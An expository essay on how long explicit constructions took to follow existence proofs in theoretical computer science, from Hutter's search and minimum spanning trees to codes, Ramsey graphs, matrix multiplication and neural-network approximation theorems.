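Levin's search is of little use when checking an answer is about as hard as finding it. Multiplying two n × n matrices is an example in Hutter (2002), *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*. Hutter's own method avoids the check by searching for proofs. It starts from a precise specification of the problem, such as a slow program known to be right, and runs three processes together:

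- The first, with 10% of the computing time, goes through all possible proofs in a formal system. Whenever it comes to a proof that some program always gives the specified answers within some time bound, it adds the program and the bound to a list.
- The second, also with 10%, works out what each bound on the list comes to for the input at hand, and keeps track of the program with the lowest.
- The third, with 80%, runs the program that currently has the lowest bound for 1 step, then 2, 4, 8 and so on, starting afresh each time. It switches whenever the second process turns up a better program, and it outputs the first answer it gets.

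Once the method has found the best program, the large factor no longer applies. If that program's time bound is t steps, the last run is allowed at most 2t steps, and all the runs together take less than 4t. These runs get 80% of the computing time, so the total is less than 5t. Hutter's method is therefore at most five times slower than any program with a provable time bound, apart from the time needed to compute the bound and find the proof.

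Those last two terms now contain the exponential. Hutter estimates that finding the proof takes at least 40 × 2ᵖ⁺¹ steps, where p is the length of the proof in bits. Even a proof of 1,000 bits, or 125 characters, would take more than 10³⁰² steps. This number of steps is the same for every input, so it becomes negligible for large enough inputs, but no one will ever have an input that large. Hutter calls the bounds on these constants "tremendous".

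Hutter's illustration also shows that such a guarantee reveals little about which algorithms exist. The standard way to multiply matrices takes about 2n³ steps, and faster methods reduce the exponent to 2.81 or below. Hutter wrote that if an algorithm taking about n² log n steps exists, his program already multiplies matrices at that rate. According to Computational Complexity (2026), OpenAI proved in November 2026 that any method using only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division needs at least n²·²⁵/2 multiplications or divisions, so no method of that kind can run in about n² log n steps. Hutter's theorem is still true, because it guarantees only that his program matches whatever algorithms exist.

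Hutter also concludes that if a function has a short specification, one of the shortest programs for it is nearly the fastest, because his program consists of the specification plus a fixed routine. A person could read this program and follow every step, but they would learn only how to search through proofs and nothing about the method that eventually produces the answers. A short and clear program can therefore satisfy the readability claim without explaining how to do the task.

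### Tasks that have neither a check nor a specification

For many learned behaviours, neither method works. No simple program can determine whether a translation is good, and nobody has a formal definition of a good translation to use in a proof. Hutter says that his theorem does not help with poorly specified problems.

One can still search for a program that reproduces a set of recorded examples, since it is easy to check whether a program does so. Levin regards learning from data as a search for short, fast programs that fit the observations. He builds on Ray Solomonoff's principle that the likelihood of an extrapolation falls exponentially as its shortest description gets longer.

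A small demonstration that cybertronai published on GitHub uses Levin's search, which tries short programs first. The task is to add up the positions of the ones in a row of 100 bits, given only three examples. Gradient descent on a single layer of weights fits the examples but usually fails on other inputs. After 58 attempts, Levin's search found a three-symbol program that produces the right weights. It succeeded so quickly because the rule is very short in the small language chosen for the demonstration. The search could not feasibly find a behaviour whose shortest program is millions of bits long. As with a trained model, success on the examples does not prove that the program works on other inputs.

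### An optimal algorithm of unknown speed

Research on minimum spanning trees produced a program of this kind without an enormous factor in its running time. Levin's and Hutter's programs are too slow to be useful, and on their own they may make writing down a program before knowing what it achieves look like a trick.

Suppose a company wants to connect n towns by cable and can choose from m possible links between pairs of towns, each with a cost. A spanning tree is a set of links that connects all the towns without forming a loop, and a minimum spanning tree is one with the lowest total cost. For three towns with links costing 3, 4 and 5, the minimum spanning tree consists of the links costing 3 and 4.

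In the comparison model, an algorithm can learn about the costs only by comparing two at a time, not by reading their digits. For a fixed map of links, one can draw such an algorithm as a decision tree, in which each branching point is a comparison and its two branches are the possible outcomes. Two comparisons are always enough for the three towns. The algorithm compares any two links, compares the more expensive one with the third, and leaves out the more expensive link of that second pair. The decision-tree complexity, T*(m, n), is the number of comparisons that the best decision trees need in the worst case for maps with n towns and m links.

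Any algorithm needs time at least proportional to m, because a link it never examined might be the cheapest. The open question was whether time proportional to m is also enough. Lecture slides for the University of Illinois' *Algorithms & Models of Computation* (2020) list several results that came close. Michael Fredman and Dan Willard reached linear time in 1994, but they used operations on the bits of the costs, which are not allowed in the comparison model. David Karger, Philip Klein and Robert Tarjan reached it in 1995 with an algorithm that makes random choices, but only on average over those choices. In 2000 Bernard Chazelle gave a deterministic algorithm, meaning one without random choices, that takes time proportional to m × α(m, n), where α is the inverse Ackermann function. This function grows so slowly that its value is usually about 3 or 4 in practice (Bader 2020, *1st Algorithmic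 Breakthrough in 40 years for solving the Minimum Spanning Tree*).

In 2002, Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published an algorithm that divides the map into very small pieces. For every possible map of that size, it searches by brute force for a decision tree that uses as few comparisons as possible. The pieces are so small that this search takes little time compared with the rest of the algorithm. The algorithm then applies the best tree to each piece and joins the results with methods that take linear time. Because no algorithm could use fewer comparisons on the pieces, and every algorithm needs at least linear time, Pettie and Ramachandran proved that theirs runs in time proportional to T*(m, n).

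But nobody knew what T*(m, n) was, only that it lay between a constant times m and a constant times Chazelle's m × α(m, n). In August 2026, *Find a deterministic linear-time comparison-based MST algorithm*, an entry in a catalogue of open problems, described the algorithm as "provably optimal but nobody knows how fast it is".

Levin's search could have supplied an optimal algorithm of a sort before 2002, because people had known since 1992 how to check in linear time whether a given tree is a minimum spanning tree. Levin's search is as good as any single program, up to a constant. Pettie and Ramachandran's algorithm avoids the factor 2ᴸ and is also as good as the best decision trees, which are a stronger competitor because they can have nothing in common from one size of map to the next. In Adleman's theorem, a separate circuit for each input length might do things that no single program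 can, but Pettie and Ramachandran proved that for minimum spanning trees, a separate decision tree for each map gains at most a constant factor.

### The proof that came twenty-four years later

On November 23, 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a deterministic algorithm that finds minimum spanning trees in linear time. They wrote that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", by a model called 6.2 Astra, and that their own work was to verify, simplify and clarify the argument. Aaronson calls the problem huge and says it had been open for decades. His wife, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, had spent about two years on it, he says.

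Aaronson's account does not name the comparison model, but the result he describes makes sense only in that model. He gives Chazelle's bound as the previous record for deterministic algorithms, but a linear-time algorithm that operates on the bits of the costs had been known since 1994. The open question on the University of Illinois slides was also about a deterministic linear-time algorithm in the comparison model.

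If the new algorithm works in the comparison model, then Pettie and Ramachandran's older algorithm also runs in linear time. The new algorithm takes at most c × m steps, for some constant c, so it makes at most c × m comparisons. For any fixed map, writing out those comparisons gives a decision tree at most c × m comparisons deep, so T*(m, n) is at most c × m. Pettie and Ramachandran's algorithm takes at most a constant times T*(m, n) steps, and therefore at most a constant times m.

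By 2002, people had already found a deterministic linear-time algorithm, but nobody had proved that it ran in linear time. Khanna, Putterman and Song proved this by constructing a second algorithm. A nonconstructive proof that decision trees with at most c × m comparisons exist would also have been enough, because the 2002 algorithm finds the trees it needs.

Timing the program could not have shown whether its running time was linear in m, because α(m, n) is so small on any map that fits into a computer that m × α(m, n) looks just like a constant times m.

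### A trained network is also a program in hand

A trained network resembles these programs in that its owners have all the weights and can run it, but still have to discover important facts about it. The missing facts are mostly different, though. Pettie and Ramachandran knew from the start that their algorithm always gives a minimum spanning tree, and how it does so, but not how long it takes. For a network with fixed layers, simple arithmetic gives the running time, and the open questions are whether its answers are right and how it arrives at them.

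The missing fact about the 2002 algorithm was also a precise mathematical statement, so one proof could settle it for every map. Nobody has such a statement for translation.

Pettie and Ramachandran had already proved that their program was as good as any other, and only because of that proof could people learn something about it from Khanna, Putterman and Song's result. No such theorem connects a trained network to the other programs for its task. If someone discovered a fast and readable translation algorithm, they would learn that one exists, but nothing about how accurate the existing translation models are or what procedure they use.

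## How long it took to construct what was known to exist

An *explicit construction* is an efficient procedure that produces an object previously known only to exist. Constructions have followed proofs of existence by as little as four weeks and as much as several decades.

| Object | Proof of existence | Construction | What closed the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphs with no large fully joined or fully unjoined set (Ramsey graphs) | 1947 | Partial, most recently in 2023 | Research on weak random sources; still short of the 1947 bound |
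| Codes that reach a noisy channel's capacity | 1948 | 1966 in theory, 2009 with fast decoding | Exhaustive search on short blocks, then a recursive construction |
| Sparse but well-connected graphs (expanders) | 1967 | 1973 | Group theory |
| Solutions to loosely linked constraints (the local lemma) | 1975 | 2010 | A new proof that is itself an algorithm |
| Short lists of directions that explore every maze | 1979 | 2005, for a variant | Removal of randomness |
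| Two inputs with the same SHA-1 hash | 1995 | 2017 | Cryptanalysis and large-scale search |
| Matrix multiplication with an exponent arbitrarily close to 2.25 | October 2, 2026 | October 30, 2026 | Explicit identities in place of an abstract duality theorem |

### Error-correcting codes

Suppose a noisy channel flips each bit with a probability of 11%. If the sender repeats every bit three times and the receiver takes the majority, the message triples in length and about 3.4% of its bits still come out wrong. Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that, with little more than two transmitted bits for each bit of the message, they can make the chance of any error as small as they like, provided the message is long enough. The limiting rate, in message bits per transmitted bit, is the channel's capacity. For a channel that flips bits with probability p, it is 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which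 is about one half when p is 0.11.

The proof picks a random n-bit codeword for each possible message. The receiver gets a string that differs from the right codeword in about pn places, and looks for a codeword at that distance. If the capacity is C, any particular wrong codeword fits with probability about 2^(−Cn). A code with rate R has 2^(Rn) codewords, so the chance that some wrong one fits is at most about 2^((R − C)n), which shrinks towards zero as n grows if R is below C. Random codes are therefore good on average, so at least one good code exists.

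Nobody could use such a code, because for messages of 1,000 bits the list of codewords has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ entries. In 1955 Peter Elias showed that codes with a simple structure do just as well. The sender multiplies the message by a fixed random matrix of zeros and ones, which takes about two million bits to store for 1,000-bit messages. After that, good codes were easy to find and to send with, but the receiver still had no fast way to work out which message a garbled string came from.

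In 1966, David Forney solved, in theory, the problem of coding efficiently at rates near capacity. He cut the message into short blocks, found a good code for the blocks by exhaustive search, and added an algebraic code to correct blocks the receiver decodes wrongly. The running time is polynomial in the length of the message, but rates closer to capacity require longer blocks, and the work on each block grows exponentially with its length. Pettie and Ramachandran's spanning-tree algorithm also limits exhaustive search to small pieces, but its pieces can stay tiny.

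Robert Gallager described a promising family of codes in 1960, but the computers of the time could not handle it, and most researchers ignored it for three decades. In 1993 Claude Berrou and colleagues presented turbo codes, which came close to capacity in simulations. Theorists then spent years working out why the codes performed so well.

Erdal Arıkan's polar codes, published in 2009, have a fast decoder and a proof that they reach capacity. They are easiest to follow on a channel that loses each bit with probability 1/2 instead of flipping it. To send two bits u and v, the sender transmits u + v (modulo 2) and v. The receiver works out u first, which requires both transmissions to arrive, so u is lost with probability 3/4. Once the receiver knows u, it can get v from either transmission, so v is lost with probability only 1/4. Applying the same step to pairs of such positions gives loss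 probabilities of 15/16, 9/16, 7/16 and 1/16. The average is still 1/2, but with more rounds almost every position becomes either nearly perfect or nearly useless. The sender puts the message in the good positions, about half of the total, and zeros in the rest.

Shannon's result is about random errors. If the code must instead correct a given number of errors wherever they fall, mathematicians still do not know the size of the largest code that exists. In August 2026 an OpenAI model exponentially improved the upper bounds on the size of binary codes of this kind, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

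### The local lemma

Suppose a logical formula has a million clauses. Each clause lists ten conditions on ten different variables, such as "x is true" or "y is false", and fails only if all ten are unmet. If coin tosses set the variables, each clause fails with probability 1/1,024, so about 977 clauses fail on average. If the clauses were independent, the chance that none fails would be about 10⁻⁴²⁴. The union bound can't be used to show that some setting satisfies every clause, because the failure probabilities add up to about 977, far more than 1.

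The local lemma, which Paul Erdős and László Lovász published in 1975, guarantees that a satisfying assignment exists if no clause has too many neighbours (other clauses that share a variable with it). If each clause fails with probability p and has at most D neighbours, an assignment exists whenever e × p × (D + 1) is at most 1, where e is about 2.718. With p = 1/1,024, D can be as high as 375, however many clauses there are. But the proof doesn't show how to find the assignment, and random guessing could take something like 10⁴²⁴ attempts.

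József Beck found an efficient algorithm in 1991, but for much sparser formulas. With 480 variables per clause, it could handle about a thousand neighbours, where the lemma allows about 10¹⁴⁴. Robin Moser and Gábor Tardos reached the lemma's own limit in 2010 with a much simpler procedure:

1. Toss a coin for every variable.
2. If any clause fails, pick one and toss new coins for its ten variables.
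3. Repeat the second step until no clause fails.

New values for one clause can make its neighbours fail, but Moser and Tardos proved that the expected number of repetitions is at most the number of clauses divided by the maximum number of neighbours per clause. For a million clauses with up to 375 neighbours each, that limit is about 2,667.

A 2009 proof by Moser, for a slightly different version of the procedure, makes it easier to see why the procedure stops. After tossing new coins for a clause, this version deals with any failed clauses next to it before going on. Suppose each clause has at most 100 neighbours, and someone logs each clause the procedure handles. Seven bits are enough to identify a clause from among another clause and its neighbours, and two more record when the procedure starts and finishes a clause. Only one combination of values makes a given clause fail, so each log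 entry shows the ten values that the procedure was about to replace. A reader of the log can therefore recover every coin toss by working backwards from the final assignment.

Each repetition uses ten new coin tosses but adds only nine bits to the log. In a long run, the log and the final assignment would together describe the tosses in fewer bits than there were tosses. Very few strings have a description much shorter than themselves, so long runs are very unlikely. This argument also proves that a satisfying assignment exists, since the procedure stops only when it has one.

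### Exploring a maze without a map

A walker in a maze of n rooms, each with three numbered doors, follows a fixed list of door numbers. In 1979 Romas Aleliunas, Richard Karp, Richard Lipton, László Lovász and Charles Rackoff proved that for every n there is a list, of length polynomial in n, that takes the walker through every room of every connected maze of that size from any starting room.

The proof begins with a walker who picks doors at random. In a maze of n rooms, the walker sees every room within 3n² steps on average, and so misses a room in 6n² steps with probability at most 1/2. Each of the 3n doors leads to one of n rooms, so there are at most n to the power 3n + 1 combinations of a maze and a starting room. For 100 rooms this is about 2²⁰⁰⁰. Repeating the random walk a little over 2,000 times brings the chance of failure for any one combination below 2⁻²⁰⁰⁰. By the union bound,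 the chance that a random list of doors fails for at least one combination is then below 1, so some list of about 120 million door numbers works for all of them, though the proof doesn't identify it.

Such lists matter for computing with very little memory. An algorithm runs in logarithmic space if its memory grows only in proportion to log n. In a maze of a million rooms, a room number takes 20 bits, so such an algorithm can remember a few room numbers but not which rooms it has visited. A random walker can check whether two rooms are connected, because it needs to remember only the current room, the target and the number of steps taken. It was unclear whether an algorithm without coin tosses could do the same.

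In 2005 Omer Reingold showed that one can. His algorithm alternates two operations on the maze. The first replaces corridors with all walks of a fixed length, which brings distant rooms closer together but gives each room more doors. The second, the zig-zag product, reduces the number of doors to a constant again and loses only part of the gain. After about log n rounds, any two connected rooms are at most a constant times log n steps apart. There are only polynomially many routes of that length, and each is short enough to store in memory, so the algorithm tries them all. It never stores the altered maze, because it can use the original to compute where any door in the altered maze leads, with a constant amount of extra memory for each round.

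Reingold's method also produces polynomial-length lists of directions, but each direction is relative to the door through which the walker entered. The 1979 proof was about lists of absolute door numbers, and his method constructs such lists only for mazes in which no two doors with the same number lead into the same room.

The broader question was whether coin tosses ever help an algorithm that has only logarithmic space. By the same reasoning as in Adleman's theorem, a good string of tosses exists for each input length. Researchers only suspected that a single algorithm could do without such a string. Its existence would have followed from circuit lower bounds that they believed but could not prove. The best general result, by Michael Saks and Shiyu Zhou in 1995, needed memory proportional to (log n)³ᐟ², and William Hoza improved this by only a tiny factor in 2021. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI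 released a proof that the randomness can be removed entirely within logarithmic space. *Open No More* (Fortnow 2026) lists this proof and two other results from the release as part of a day that brought more progress in the theory of computing than the previous three decades.

### Ramsey graphs

A clique is a set of vertices that are all joined to one another, and an independent set is one in which no two are joined. In 1947 Erdős proved that some graph with 2ⁿ vertices has neither a clique nor an independent set of size 2n. For n = 10, the graph has 1,024 vertices, and each pair is joined independently with probability 1/2. There are fewer than 2¹³⁹ sets of 20 vertices. Each contains 190 pairs, so it is a clique or an independent set with probability 2⁻¹⁸⁹. The chance that the graph has a clique or an independent set of 20 vertices is therefore less than 2⁻⁵⁰.

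With 1,024 vertices, a computer can toss the coins. With 2¹⁰⁰ vertices, nobody could store the results, so an explicit construction has to be a fast program that takes the names of two vertices and computes whether they are joined. Zsigmond Nagy gave an example in 1972. Each vertex is a set of three numbers from 1 to m, and two vertices are joined if their sets have exactly one number in common. A short algebraic argument shows that no clique or independent set has more than m members. With m = 19, the graph avoids both at size 20 and has 969 vertices, almost as many as Erdős's 1,024. But to avoid both at size 40, Nagy's graph has only 9,139 vertices, while Erdős's has more than a million.

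Better constructions came slowly. For a graph with 2ⁿ vertices, they guarantee that every clique and independent set is smaller than roughly the following sizes, where C stands for a constant that differs from row to row:

| Result | Size, for 2ⁿ vertices |
|---|---|
| Erdős, 1947 (existence only) | 2n |
| Nagy, 1972 | 2 to the power n/3 |
| Peter Frankl and Richard Wilson, 1981 | 2 to the power C√(n log n) |
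| Eshan Chattopadhyay and David Zuckerman, 2016 | 2 to the power (log n)ᶜ |
| Xin Li, 2023 | nᶜ |

The last two came from research on a different problem. A two-source extractor takes two independent strings of n bits, each from an unreliable source of randomness, and turns them into a nearly fair coin toss. A source has k bits of entropy if no string comes up with probability greater than 2⁻ᵏ. An extractor that works whenever both sources have k bits of entropy can be used to define a graph whose vertices are the n-bit strings, with the extractor's output determining whether two vertices are joined. If both strings are drawn uniformly at random from any set of 2ᵏ vertices, each source has k bits of entropy, so the output must be 0 about as often as 1. The set therefore contains both joined and unjoined pairs, and is neither a clique nor an independent set.

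*Asymptotically Optimal Two Source Extractors for Arbitrary Constant Entropy Rate* (2026) recounts that random choice proves extractors exist for sources with little more than log n bits of entropy. Benny Chor and Oded Goldreich's early explicit extractor needed more than n/2 bits, and getting below that for both sources was a major open problem for years. In November 2026 extractors still provided the best explicit Ramsey graphs. Li's constructions achieve the right kind of bound, a power of n, but even n² is still far above the 2n that Erdős proved possible in 1947.

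### Matrix multiplication

In all of these cases except the algorithm for logarithmic space, people had a proof of existence before they began to look for a construction. The search for faster matrix multiplication mostly proceeded without such a proof.

Multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices in the usual way takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. Each multiplies a sum or difference of entries from the first matrix by one from the second, for example (a₁₁ + a₂₂) × (b₁₁ + b₂₂), and adding and subtracting the results gives the four entries of the answer. The entries can be matrices themselves, so the method also works on large matrices cut into four blocks, and can be used again to multiply the blocks. For 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, Xataka's *Hemos pasado 57 años buscando el 'santo grial' de las multiplicaciones* gives the total as 282,475,249 multiplications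 instead of 1,073,741,824. For n × n matrices, the number of steps grows like n²·⁸¹ instead of n³.

Strassen's method, applied twice, multiplies 4 × 4 matrices using 49 multiplications. Exhaustive search for a better method is impractical because even 3 × 3 matrices have more possible algorithms than there are atoms in the universe, as the DeepMind researcher Alhussein Fawzi explained in Quanta Magazine's *AI Reveals New Possibilities in Matrix Multiplication*. Fawzi and colleagues built AlphaTensor, which DeepMind (2022) presented as the first AI system to discover new, efficient and provably correct algorithms for basic tasks such as matrix multiplication. AlphaTensor plays a game on a three-dimensional array of numbers that represents the matrix product. Each move subtracts the contribution of one multiplication, and the aim is to reduce the array to zeros in as few moves as possible.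 For 4 × 4 matrices in arithmetic modulo 2, AlphaTensor found a method that uses 47 multiplications.

That method doesn't work for ordinary numbers. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to rewrite programs and keeps the versions that score best, found one with 48 multiplications for matrices of complex numbers. *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* (Kasanmascheff) compares it with Strassen's 49. Nobody had proved that methods with 7, 47 or 48 multiplications existed until they were found, and anyone can check them by multiplying out the brackets.

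These discoveries make a modest difference on large matrices. Used repeatedly, the 48-multiplication method takes about n²·⁷⁹ multiplications, compared with n²·⁸¹ for Strassen's. Theorists had long before found methods with much lower exponents, but the constant factors in those methods are too large for practical use. By 2026 the lowest known exponent was just below 2.3712.

In October 2026 OpenAI lowered the upper bound on the matrix multiplication exponent to 9/4, or 2.25, with a proof that doesn't give the algorithm. The proof considers a family of numerical measures of how hard a multiplication task is, and shows that the value for matrix multiplication is small enough on every one. By a duality theorem of Strassen's, an algorithm of the corresponding speed must then exist. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026), a survey of 38 groups of results from OpenAI's release, lists "existence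 instead of construction" as a recurring pattern.

Once OpenAI proved this, a blind search through all possible identities was bound to succeed eventually, because a computer can check each identity with simple algebra. Nobody had to run that search, because Pass (2026) constructed the algorithms explicitly within four weeks in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*.

Pass starts from a trick for multiplying many polynomials P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on by the same polynomial A. The method multiplies A by the differences P₁ − zP₂, P₂ − zP₃ and so on, where z is the polynomials' variable. Shifting the results by suitable powers of z and adding them cancels the middle terms, which leaves only the first and last products, at opposite ends of a long polynomial. The other products then follow one by one from the multiplied differences, so c multiplications give c + 1 products. The zeros between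 the two ends leave room for the useful part of one more product, which makes c + 2.

The differences are slightly longer than the original polynomials, which eats up part of the gain. Repeating the trick in many variables multiplies what remains, and Pass turns the result into an identity like Strassen's for much larger blocks. For a given c, this achieves any exponent above

3/2 × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c).

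With c = 10 this is about 2.367, already below the old record, and as c grows it approaches 9/4. Pass calls the algorithm "galactic" because its constant factors are enormous. Although the algorithm is fully explicit, nobody will use it to multiply matrices in practice.

Many researchers had hoped for an exponent of 2, the lowest conceivable, since just writing down the answer takes n² steps. Decades of steady progress had looked like evidence that such an algorithm existed, but Quanta Magazine's *Mathematicians Inch Closer to Matrix Multiplication Goal* (2021), which described that progress, noted that no one knew whether the goal was reachable. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) found that no combination of the ingredients of the October proof could get below 9/4. That left open whether other ingredients could, until OpenAI's lower bound of November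 2026 ruled it out. Kasanmascheff reports that the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun had announced a construction with exponent 2 in September, but it cannot work, because OpenAI's bound has a computer-checked proof.

### Solutions that exist but seem hard to find

For some problems, every input has a solution and a fast program can check it, yet finding it appears to be hard. One example is finding an equilibrium of a game, in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose each move with probability 1/3. John Nash proved around 1950 that every game with finitely many players and moves has at least one equilibrium. His 1951 proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which Brouwer had proved by the kind of nonconstructive argument he later rejected.

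In 1994 Christos Papadimitriou defined a class of problems, PPAD, that captures the reasoning behind this guarantee. Suppose up to 2ⁿ points are connected by arrows, with at most one arrow into each point and at most one out, and a fast program gives the neighbours of any point. One point has an arrow out but none in, so it starts a line, which must end somewhere because there are finitely many points. The task is to find an end. Following the arrows is sure to work, but with n = 100 the line may have 10³⁰ points.

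Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Papadimitriou, followed by Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng, showed in 2005 and 2006 that finding an equilibrium is as hard as any problem in PPAD, even with two players. (With three or more, the result concerns approximate equilibria, because exact ones may involve irrational probabilities.) A polynomial-time method for finding equilibria could therefore be used to find the ends of all such lines. Nobody has proved that no such method exists. A proof would also show that P does not equal NP, because if they were equal, all of these problems would be solvable in polynomial time.

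Factoring is similar. If 8,051 were prime, then by Fermat's little theorem, 2⁸⁰⁵⁰ would leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 8,051. It doesn't, so 8,051 has smaller factors, but the calculation doesn't reveal that they are 83 and 97. The test is quick even for numbers with hundreds of digits, but finding their factors takes far longer. In 2020 Fabrice Boudot and colleagues factored a 250-digit number from a public challenge, using the equivalent of about 2,700 years of work on one processor core. The difficulty also depends on the machine, since Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a large quantum computer could factor numbers in polynomial time.

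Hash functions show most clearly that something can exist without being known. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of almost any length into a string of 256 bits, which serves as its fingerprint. There are twice as many 257-bit strings as fingerprints, so at least two of those strings must share a fingerprint. Such a pair is called a collision. Someone with a collision could, for example, get a person to sign one file and then pass off the signature as belonging to the other. Finding a collision by trying strings at random would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts.

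Cryptographers usually define a system as secure if no efficient algorithm breaks it. By that definition, no single hash function can be secure. A program that prints a collision for SHA-256 only has to contain two strings of 257 bits, about 65 bytes in total, and it finishes almost instantly. That program exists for the same reason that a one-line program correctly answers whether P equals NP. Textbooks avoid the problem by considering a large family of hash functions from which someone picks one at random, because no short program can contain a collision for every member, but the functions people use in practice are fixed.

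In his 2006 paper *Formalizing Human Ignorance*, Phillip Rogaway pointed out that a fixed hash function is secure because nobody knows how to write down the program that prints a collision, and that mathematics has no obvious way to express this. He proposed proving theorems that give an explicit procedure for turning any attack on a signature scheme into a collision. These theorems don't have to state that no attack or collision-printing program exists. Anyone with an attack could run the procedure to get a collision, so as long as nobody can find collisions, nobody can break the scheme.

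The US government published the hash function SHA-1 in 1995, and collisions for it existed from that day. In 2017 Marc Stevens and colleagues published one, a pair of different PDF files with the same hash. Finding a collision by random trial would have taken about 2⁸⁰ attempts, but cryptanalysts had discovered weaknesses in the function that reduced the work to about 2⁶³.

### What closed the gaps

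Large-scale search found the SHA-1 collision and the 48-multiplication method because a computer can check each candidate quickly. Search would not work for a Ramsey graph with 2¹⁰⁰ vertices, because nobody could check a candidate. Where a random choice almost always works, researchers could try to replace the coin tosses with something predictable, as Reingold did. This took twenty-six years for mazes, and nearly eighty have not been enough for Ramsey graphs, so naming a good candidate can be hard even when almost every candidate is good. Moser and Arıkan each found a new argument that came with a procedure. Nobody could have told from the original existence proofs whether such an argument would be found, or when.

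These cases also can't be used to estimate a typical delay, because most of them are famous because someone eventually found the construction. Seventy-seven years after Shannon's counting argument showed that most Boolean functions need very large circuits, nobody has proved that any explicit function in NP needs circuits close to that size. The list of forbidden minors for knotless graphs was still incomplete in 2006. The delay so far in such unsolved cases is only a lower bound on the final delay, and leaving them out makes the average look shorter than it is.

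Recent AI successes should be read with the same caution. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that the 372 problems solved in OpenAI's October release came from about 4,000 that the company had posed to its system. That is about 9%, and each solution took about three hours of computation on average. OpenAI did not publish the list of failures, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the system does better when a solution is already known to exist, or how many of the other 3,600 or so problems required something that doesn't exist.

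## Neural networks that exist but that training does not find

A neural network's layout fixes how many neurons it has and how they connect, and training sets the weights. Three separate questions arise for a given layout and task: whether any weights make the layout do the task, whether some algorithm could compute such weights from examples, and whether gradient descent finds them. For a few simple tasks, researchers know a good deal about all three, and the answers often differ.

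### What universal approximation guarantees

People often explain the success of neural networks by the universal approximation theorem, which concerns only the existence of weights. It applies to networks with one hidden layer, which compute a sum

c₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + c_Nσ(w_N·x + b_N).

Here x is an input of d numbers, N is the number of neurons, and σ is the activation function, the fixed operation that each neuron applies. The w's, b's and c's are the weights. *The Mathematics of Adversarial Attacks in AI* (Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić, 2021) gives the theorem for any continuous σ. Such sums can approximate every continuous function if and only if σ is not a polynomial. This means that for every continuous function f, every closed and bounded region and every ε > 0, some N and some weights keep the output within ε of f(x) everywhere in the region. Polynomials fail because a sum of polynomials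 of degree at most m is also a polynomial of degree at most m.

The theorem sets no limit on N. A network with a few layers could, for example, interpolate between stored values of f on a fine grid, which is little better than a lookup table. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, so a grid with ten points for each would have 10³⁰⁷² points. Extra layers sometimes greatly reduce the number of neurons needed. *Rosenblatt's First Theorem and Frugality of Deep Learning* constructs two networks for a puzzle about tracing n tangled paths to their ends. The number of neurons grows at least as fast as n! with one hidden layer (10! is about 3.6 million), but only like n² in the deep network.

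*Provable limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2018) notes a more useful guarantee: if a program computes a yes-or-no function of bits in T steps, then a network of size about T² computes it too. So if an efficient program exists for such a function, an efficient network also exists, but writing down the network requires the program first.

The universal approximation theorem takes the target function f as given at every point, whereas training has only finitely many examples, which infinitely many continuous functions fit equally well. The theorem also provides no method for finding the weights.

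### A stable network of a different size

A change too small for a person to see can make an accurate image-classifying network give the wrong label. Bastounis and colleagues proved that on certain tasks every accurate network of a given layout has this weakness, although a network with another layout is both accurate and stable.

In a simple case of their construction, each data point is a pair of numbers. The first numbers are 2/3, 2/5, 2/7, 2/9 and so on, and the labels alternate 0, 1, 0, 1. The true rule uses only the first number. It divides 1 by that number, rounds up, and gives the label 1 if the result is odd and 0 otherwise. The second number is 0 for points with label 0 and some tiny δ for points with label 1.

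A network can get every label right by dividing the second number by δ, and it will also be right on new points of the same kind. If δ is then subtracted from the second number of each point labelled 1, the true labels stay the same, but only the first number now distinguishes them. This change can be arbitrarily small. If the network's neurons use ReLU, the activation function that replaces negative values with zero, its output along any line consists of straight pieces. With hidden layers of N₁, N₂, … neurons, there are at most (N₁ + 1)(N₂ + 1)… pieces, so the output can't keep alternating between 0 and 1. Given three times as many points as that, the network must get some wrong. It still gets the points labelled 0 right because they haven't moved, so all the mistakes are on the shifted points. A large enough network could follow every alternation of the labels along the first number and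 ignore the second.

The full theorem covers uncountably many classification functions and, for each, uncountably many ways of drawing data at random. With high probability, some network of the chosen layout labels all the training and test data correctly. But for every network of that layout, a single tiny change to at most two input numbers produces wrong answers on several of the points.

The theorem requires the number of data points to be at least the product (N₁ + 1)(N₂ + 1)… raised to the power 3/2, up to a constant factor. This is about 1,000 points for one hidden layer of 100 neurons, but about 10³⁰ for ten such layers, which is more than anyone will ever collect. For the other network, with 1,000 training points and a 10% allowance for unlucky data, the theorem guarantees stability only against changes smaller than about 10⁻¹⁶, again up to a constant factor.

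Bastounis and colleagues conclude that accurate and stable networks exist but that deep learning does not find them. This is true of training with a fixed layout because, by their theorem, no weights in that layout make the network both accurate and stable. A better training method could not help unless it also changed the size of the network.

A larger network might still not learn the true rule, because it could use the second number instead. Thesing, Antun and Hansen (2019), in *What do AI algorithms actually learn?*, illustrate this problem with a person who learns a foreign word from pictures of fire trucks that all happen to have a small blue line in the corner. The word could mean "fire truck", "blue line" or "line". They conjecture that training generally picks up such accidental patterns because they are simpler than the real one. They offer experiments on image classifiers as support,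 and accept that nobody could prove the conjecture by mathematics alone.

### Networks that no algorithm can compute

A second theorem by Bastounis and colleagues concerns algorithms that can't read the training data exactly but can ask for every number to any accuracy they need. The task is to work out what a nearly optimal network of a given layout would output on the training data. For certain data sets, no such algorithm can do this with probability above 1/2, even if it makes random choices and has unlimited time.

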